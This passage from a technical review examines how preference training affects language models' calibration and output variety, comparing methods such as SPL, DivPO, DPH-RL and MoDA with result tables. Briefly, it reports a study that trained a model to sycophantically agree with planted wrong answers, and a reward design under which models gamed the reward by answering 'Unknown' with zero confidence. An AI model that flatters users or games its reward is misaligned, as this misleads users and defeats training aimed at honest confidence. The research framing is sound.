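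If all ten samples agree on each of a set of questions, every question gets the same agreement score, so agreement can't be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of error detection is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Agreement on these questions has an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing. The entropy of the next-token distribution did slightly better on them, at 0.603. Preference training had reduced this entropy but not eliminated it. In Zephyr, it fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO.

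When asked to assess its own TruthfulQA answers, the model labelled 89.7% of them true, but only 41.9% were correct. Its labels were worse than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Objectives with no term for honest confidence

Overconfidence can also come straight from the objective, with no advantage for answers that started out likely. Suppose that on a certain kind of question the best available answer, A, is right 70% of the time and the alternative, B, is right 30% of the time, and that nothing in the question shows which case applies. Let $q$ be the probability the model gives to A. In pretraining, the average loss is

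$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper, meaning that accurate probabilities minimise it. If training instead pays 1 for a right answer, the average reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

and this is highest at $q = 1$. With a KL penalty and a small β, the target still gives A nearly all the probability, even if the reference model had no favourite. This is not sharpening, but someone who measured only ECE would see the same kind of overconfidence.

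DPO's loss is a proper scoring rule for a different quantity, the probability that raters prefer one answer to another. A small β amplifies that preference in the same way.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses this difference between losses to predict which training stages break calibration, and tests the prediction on Mistral-7B and two Zephyr checkpoints built from it. The base and SFT models were fairly well calibrated, and the DPO model was significantly worse. Ten samples from Liu's similar Zephyr model still fell into about eight groups of answers after DPO, so a model can evidently lose calibration while keeping much of its variety.

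Raters' preferences may affect stated confidence more than the loss does. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) scored different ways of phrasing an answer with a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Plain statements averaged 4.03, answers with emphatic markers of certainty 0.82, and hedged answers −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between plain and hedged answers means the plain answer wins more than 99% of the time. Emphasis also lowered the score, so this reward model rewards the absence of hedging rather than added certainty. Language models still preferred confident wording to hedged wording at the highest temperature tested, as expected, because raising the temperature narrows a preference without reversing it.

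But rewarding confident language doesn't necessarily affect answer probabilities. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt, with a bonus for words that express certainty. Although the title refers to a collapse, ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103 (p = 0.38).

This null result has limits. Training lasted 750 steps under a KL penalty, and the model already corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts before training, so it may never have become very sycophantic. The test questions also contained no planted answers. The 95% intervals were about 0.05 wide, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, though probably not one as large as Hu and colleagues found in commercially tuned models.

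### Repairing confidence

The simplest repair, given access to the weights, is to average the tuned model's weights with the base model's. Hu and colleagues interpolated between the two, with λ as the tuned model's share. The table shows two of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, on BBH (a set of hard reasoning tasks) and GPQA.

| | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy | Merged accuracy | Tuned ECE | Merged ECE |
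| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBH, λ = 0.9 | 46.5% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 0.198 | 0.074 |
| GPQA, λ = 0.7 | 31.5% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 0.320 | 0.065 |

Both merged models were at least as accurate as either parent, which no temperature could achieve. Merging also gave a better balance of variety and usefulness on a test of open-ended generation. These results use the best mixture for each test, so a developer who had to choose λ in advance would probably do somewhat worse. Hu and colleagues suggest λ = 0.5 as a default. A larger share of the base model also weakens instruction following and makes toxic output more common.

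In a related experiment, the study of GPT-4o's sampling failures scaled the change in weights between OLMo-2's base and SFT versions and measured the sampling error at each scale. The error was 0.236 with none of the change, 0.317 with all of it, and 0.410 with 125% of it. The size of the weight change therefore seems to control both problems.

Temperature scaling normally requires questions with known answers. Dual-Align, a method from Luo and colleagues, uses the base model instead of an answer key. It fits one temperature that brings the tuned model's answer probabilities close to the base model's. Matching probabilities works badly on questions where the two models disagree, because the base model's low confidence in the new answer is weak evidence of whether that answer is right. For those questions, Dual-Align gives more weight to matching how steadily the answer forms across the layers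 after the point of divergence. On MMLU, ECE fell to 0.029 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.024 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.052 for Gemma-3-27B, close to what a temperature fitted with labels achieves. Matching the answer probabilities alone barely helped Llama, leaving its ECE at 0.103.

Specific parts of the network may control a model's stated confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated confidence scores in two 3-billion-parameter models to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Shifting the activity of ten of them while the model stated its confidence cut ECE on a set of factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama-3.2-3B. The Llama result is less impressive than its ECE suggests, because its Brier score of 0.161 is about what a model gets if it is right a fifth of the time and states 20% confidence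 in every answer. A weaker shift gave Llama a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146).

Another approach is to put the missing term into the reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, had models give an answer together with a confidence $c$. One of their rewards is $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

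$$p\big[1-(1-c)^2\big] - (1-p)c^2 = 2pc - c^2$$

The expected reward is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, and it earns more reward by being right more often. A reward for correctness alone doesn't depend on $c$, and the models trained with it ended up the most overconfident.

Doubling the penalty on miscalibration changes the best achievable reward to $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. On a hard question, the model then earns more reward by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on reading questions with some of the source material removed.

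| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With calibration penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With doubled penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

On one set of mathematics problems, the doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero, and some of the trained models answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. The single penalty kept accuracy close to that of models trained with the correctness-only reward on most datasets, and left the models well calibrated.

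Such a reward corrects only the model's stated confidence. A policy that always answers A, and says each time that it is 70% sure, earns the full reward if A is right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence is then accurate, even though its samples are all the same.

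## Training methods meant to preserve variety

If a suspected cause really reduces the variety of a model's answers, removing it should restore variety without making the answers worse. But most methods that researchers have tried also add an incentive for rare or different answers, and a strong enough incentive will increase variety regardless of what had reduced it.

### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

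The KL penalty combines a reward for entropy with a penalty on outputs that the reference model finds unlikely, and β sets the weight of both. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give each part its own weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y) - \alpha\log\pi(y) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

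Here α is the weight on entropy and has nothing to do with the strength of typicality bias. Setting α = β gives the usual objective. Moving the reward and the reference term inside the logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = -\alpha\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}}$$

As with the ordinary objective, the best policy is proportional to the denominator:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

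The target odds between two equally rewarded answers are therefore the reference odds raised to the power β/α. If α is larger than β, this power is below one, so the odds move closer to even, which is the opposite of sharpening. For example, if α is twice β, odds of 4 to 1 become 2 to 1.

Raising α also makes wrong answers more likely. In the three-answer example with β = 0.1, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the target probabilities of the good answers A and B from 71% and 29% to 61% and 39%, and raises that of the wrong answer C from 0.002% to 0.3%. The new target is the old one raised to the power β/α and rescaled, so Slocum and colleagues call α/β a global temperature. Unlike ordinary temperature, it never changes which complete answer is most likely.

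SPL flattens the odds whatever caused the narrowing. If raters reward familiarity with strength $b$, the power on the reference probabilities becomes (β + b)/α, and setting α = β + b restores the original odds exactly. A larger α would also counteract gradients that favour likely outputs. Because SPL could work under any of the suspected causes, its success doesn't show which one is responsible.

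Raising β in ordinary training may provide part of SPL's benefit without separate weights. In the example of a 60–40 preference and an 80–20 reference model, the usual target at β = 0.1 gives A a probability of 99.6%. SPL with α = 0.2 lowers this to 93.8%, while ordinary training with β = 0.2 would lower it to 96.8%. Slocum and colleagues kept β at 0.1 in every run, so their experiments don't distinguish the effect of separate weights from that of a higher β.

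In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on Anthropic-HH, SPL gave more variety than DPO with a raised temperature at the same quality. This held for all nine combinations of three variety measures and three quality measures. On six of the nine, SPL also beat DPO combined with sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens.

The models stayed mostly readable even at a global temperature of 11, although the target distribution would probably produce gibberish at that setting. If 32,000 nonsensical tokens each have a probability of one in a billion at some position, raising these probabilities to the power 1/11 gives each token a weight of about 0.15, and together they far outweigh the sensible ones. The trained models must have stopped well short of the target, perhaps because their DPO-style loss compares only readable answers.

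A second experiment used mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems solved in one attempt and in 128.

| | DPO, 1 | DPO, 128 | DPO at temperature 1.1, 1 | DPO at temperature 1.1, 128 | SPL at α/β = 1.1, 1 | SPL at α/β = 1.1, 128 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 34.2 | 98.8 | 26.4 | 98.5 | 24.3 | 98.4 |
| Medium | 9.0 | 85.3 | 6.1 | 80.2 | 5.8 | 81.1 |
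| Hard | 1.4 | 48.8 | 1.2 | 54.1 | 1.2 | 58.3 |

SPL solved more of the hard problems when given many attempts, but its single-attempt accuracy on easy problems fell by almost a third. When both methods also cut off unlikely tokens, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on the hard MATH problems.

SPL also improved calibration on multiple-choice questions, with similar accuracy. Each answer to these questions is a single token, so global temperature and ordinary temperature have the same effect. The result therefore agrees with the earlier finding that a higher temperature reduces overconfidence.

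### Rare good answers against common poor ones

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps DPO's loss but changes the pairs it trains on. The method, DivPO, samples a pool of answers to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. The preferred answer is the rarest of those near the top of the score range, and the rejected answer is the most common of those near the bottom. A threshold ρ sets how near they must be, as a percentage of the range. If scores run from 0.10 to 0.20 and ρ is 30%, the preferred answer must score at least 0.17 and the rejected one at most 0.13. With ρ at zero, the pair is the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, as in much ordinary DPO training.

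Rarity can mean a low probability under the model, unusual words, or a rating from another language model. Under any of these definitions, the pairs now favor rare answers, which is roughly the reverse of typicality bias. DivPO also makes squeezing less likely, because it pushes down common answers rather than improbable ones. Testing the changes to the preferred and rejected answers separately would show which matters more.

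Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed format. For ordinary DPO, they used correctly formatted answers as preferred and badly formatted ones as rejected, so the choice of name did not affect the label. They measured variety as the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. Variety was 24% for the original model, 8.5% after online DPO, which samples new answers throughout training, and 54% after online DivPO.

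The original model's score is inflated, because only 46% of its 10,000 outputs were valid and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. Converting the percentages for first names into counts gives about 1,390 distinct names for the original model, 2,280 after offline DPO, 1,160 after online DPO and 5,190 after online DivPO. Offline DPO therefore shows no clear loss of names. Online DPO does, because it produced fewer distinct names from more than twice as many valid outputs, and its number of distinct cities fell by half. This is good evidence that training on a model's own samples can reduce its variety even when the labels are neutral. A count of names can't show whether the names the original model favoured, such as "Astrid", which it gave more than 10% of the time, gained the most.

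In open-ended writing, DivPO's gains in variety came with a larger drop in reward. When asked to list five words for a story with a given title, a model trained with DivPO at ρ = 30% produced 74.6% more distinct words than one trained with DPO, but its reward was 6.4% lower. Lanchantin and colleagues then had the original Llama model write full stories from these words. Stories from DivPO's words were more varied than the original model's once ρ reached 20%, though their reward was then slightly lower (0.1603 versus 0.1609). At ρ = 50%, they had 20% more distinct words and 5% lower reward.

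### Other divergences in RLVR

Forward and reverse KL penalties both keep the reference odds between equally rewarded answers at the optimum. During training, though, they act very differently on an answer that has nearly disappeared. If every answer has its own logit, the two penalties change the logit of answer $i$ at the rates

$$\text{reverse: } \beta\,p_i\Big(D - \log\frac{p_i}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}}\Big), \qquad \text{forward: } \beta\,(\pi_{\text{ref},i} - p_i)$$

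where $D$ is the current reverse KL divergence. Suppose the reference model gives A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and B has fallen to 0.001. The forward penalty raises B's logit at a rate of 0.199β, and the reverse penalty at only 0.0055β. The reverse penalty contains the same factor $p_i$ as the policy gradient, so its pull fades as B disappears. A forward penalty can therefore protect a rare answer during training even though it wouldn't improve the target.

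*The Choice of Divergence*, published at ICLR 2026, builds on forward KL and on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically. Its method, DPH-RL, first samples eight answers per problem from the starting model. Problems that the model usually solves go into one set, where the loss trains the policy to keep producing the starting model's correct answers. The other problems go into a second set, where the policy trains on reward with no divergence penalty. With forward KL, training on the first set amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's correct answers.

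The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on the BIRD dataset. The table gives percentage success rates on BIRD, on Spider (a set of unfamiliar databases), and on mathematics problems not part of the training. The mathematics column averages six tests with 8 to 64 attempts.

| | BIRD, 1 attempt | BIRD, 16 | Spider, 1 attempt | Spider, 16 | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
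| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| GRPO, reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| DPH-RL, close to reverse KL | 60.1 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On the training task, forward and reverse KL did equally well at 16 attempts, and both stayed below the starting model. Forward KL helped mostly on other tasks. But DPH-RL also differs from the GRPO runs in how it splits the problems and in its use of old answers. The fourth row helps to separate these effects because it uses DPH-RL with a divergence close to reverse KL. On mathematics, that version gained 9.4 of the 12.5 points that separate GRPO with reverse KL from DPH-RL with forward KL, so most of the gain there seems to come from DPH-RL's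 other changes. On Spider at 16 attempts, it closed none of the gap, so the divergence itself seems to matter there.

These results reflect forgetting at least as much as sharpening. Some of the trained models could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. Training on old answers prevents this loss even if fine-tuning never changed the relative odds of two correct answers to the same problem. Using every problem in both sets raised the Jensen–Shannon version's 16-attempt score on BIRD to 76.6%, above the starting model's, but lowered its single-attempt accuracy to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

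Other experiments do not consistently favour forward KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) got better mathematics results with reverse KL than with forward KL on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. Dymetman describes results from Kruszewski and colleagues as a trade-off, in which objectives closer to forward KL cover more of the target but are less precise.

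*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* found that a KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty made little consistent difference to GRPO, and that accuracy eventually collapsed in runs with either penalty. Its own method, Mesh Learning, gives the model four suggested approaches to each training problem. It then penalises any approach whose correct answers have gained more log-probability since training began than those of the other approaches. The penalty is zero when the gains are equal, so it directly discourages widening odds between correct approaches.

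On the 30 problems of AIME 2026, Qwen3-4B reached 56.7% accuracy with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with GRPO, and its pass@128 with Mesh Learning was 32.6 points above the baselines'. The suggestions alone brought little or no improvement. These results are stronger evidence than most that uneven growth among correct methods harms exploration, but they don't show what makes the growth uneven.

### Few direct comparisons

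Most of these methods have been tested in different ways on different models, but *Forty Shades of Blue* compares DivPO, DARLING and its own method, MoDA, on Qwen3-8B. DARLING, from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), multiplies a quality score by a diversity score and uses the result as the reward. MoDA puts a line such as "You are role 3" in the prompt and rewards each role for answering differently from the others, provided the answer is good enough.

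| | Variety of meaning | General accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 0.164 | 62.9% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 66.2% |
| DARLING | 0.312 | 57.9% |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 73.2% |

MoDA had an advantage in the variety tests because every model received the role lines but only MoDA had trained with them. Its reward also used embedding distance, the same kind of measure as the table's first column. DARLING's average comes largely from a test of proposing research papers, where its variety rose from 0.155 to 0.541 but its quality fell from 4.25 to 2.33. The gains in accuracy may partly reflect better formatting. MoDA raised GLM-4-9B's accuracy on school mathematics from 22% to 85%, far more than the model could plausibly have learned from a reward for variety.

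Automated judges add further uncertainty. In the story experiments, Lanchantin and colleagues measured quality with the same reward model that selected their training pairs. One of Slocum and colleagues' measures used a language model that rated nonsensical answers as less diverse, so it could miss variety at high temperatures. Liu proposes testing SPL and DivPO on how often ten sampled answers all fall into one group, which would at least apply the same measure to both.

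Whether there is a loss of variety for these methods to repair depends on how variety is measured. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counts only differences that matter for the task. By that measure, DPO and GRPO did not reduce the variety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's outputs and sometimes increased it. But that model had already been through preference training, which may have already removed much of its variety.

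### When less variety is better

Someone who asks for Einstein's birthday wants the same answer every time, so the task-dependent study explored a version of DARLING that rewards *similarity* on prompts with a well-specified answer and variety on the rest. With MoDA, users can choose, because the model gives ordinary single answers when they omit the role line.

Less variety can be worthwhile even in creative work. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 wrote stories that varied less in meaning than the base model's, but an AI judge preferred them more than 97% of the time. That helps a reader who wants one good story, but may not help a writer looking for ten different ideas.

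Flattening the odds can also bring back raters' mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic-HH, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise.

### What the results imply about causes

The table groups the main methods by what they change. It includes the methods from earlier sections, such as MARA and preference matching.

| What changes | Method | Main result | What it implies about the cause |
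| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Preference matching | Closer to the raters' split, but lower entropy | The reference model's odds are not the whole explanation |
| Target | SPL | More variety, lower single-attempt accuracy | Any cause fits, because SPL flattens all odds |
| Target | MARA | More kinds of answer at higher reward | Unequal starting odds hold back some good answers |
| Target | DARLING and MoDA | More variety, with mixed effects on quality | Models can learn variety, however they lost it |
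| Target | DPH-RL | Better pass@N, mostly outside the training task | Forgetting accounts for part of the loss |
| Preference data | DivPO | Far more distinct personas, lower reward on stories | The choice of pairs can control variety without having caused its loss |
| Gradient weight | Inverse probability scaling | Many more valid answers to puzzles | Probability-weighted updates can narrow a policy under equal rewards |
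| Gradient weight | Gated DPO | Preferred answers keep their probability | Pushing down unlikely answers drains other answers too |
| Gradient weight | Unlikeliness reward | More theorems solved | Ordinary training reinforces rare successes too little |
| Gradient weight | Mesh Learning | Higher accuracy and pass@128 | Uneven growth among correct methods limits exploration |
| Sampling | Verbalised sampling | Part of the lost variety returns | Training hides some variety without erasing it |
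| Finished model | Weight merging | Better calibration and a better balance of variety and usefulness | The total change in the weights matters, whichever stage made it |
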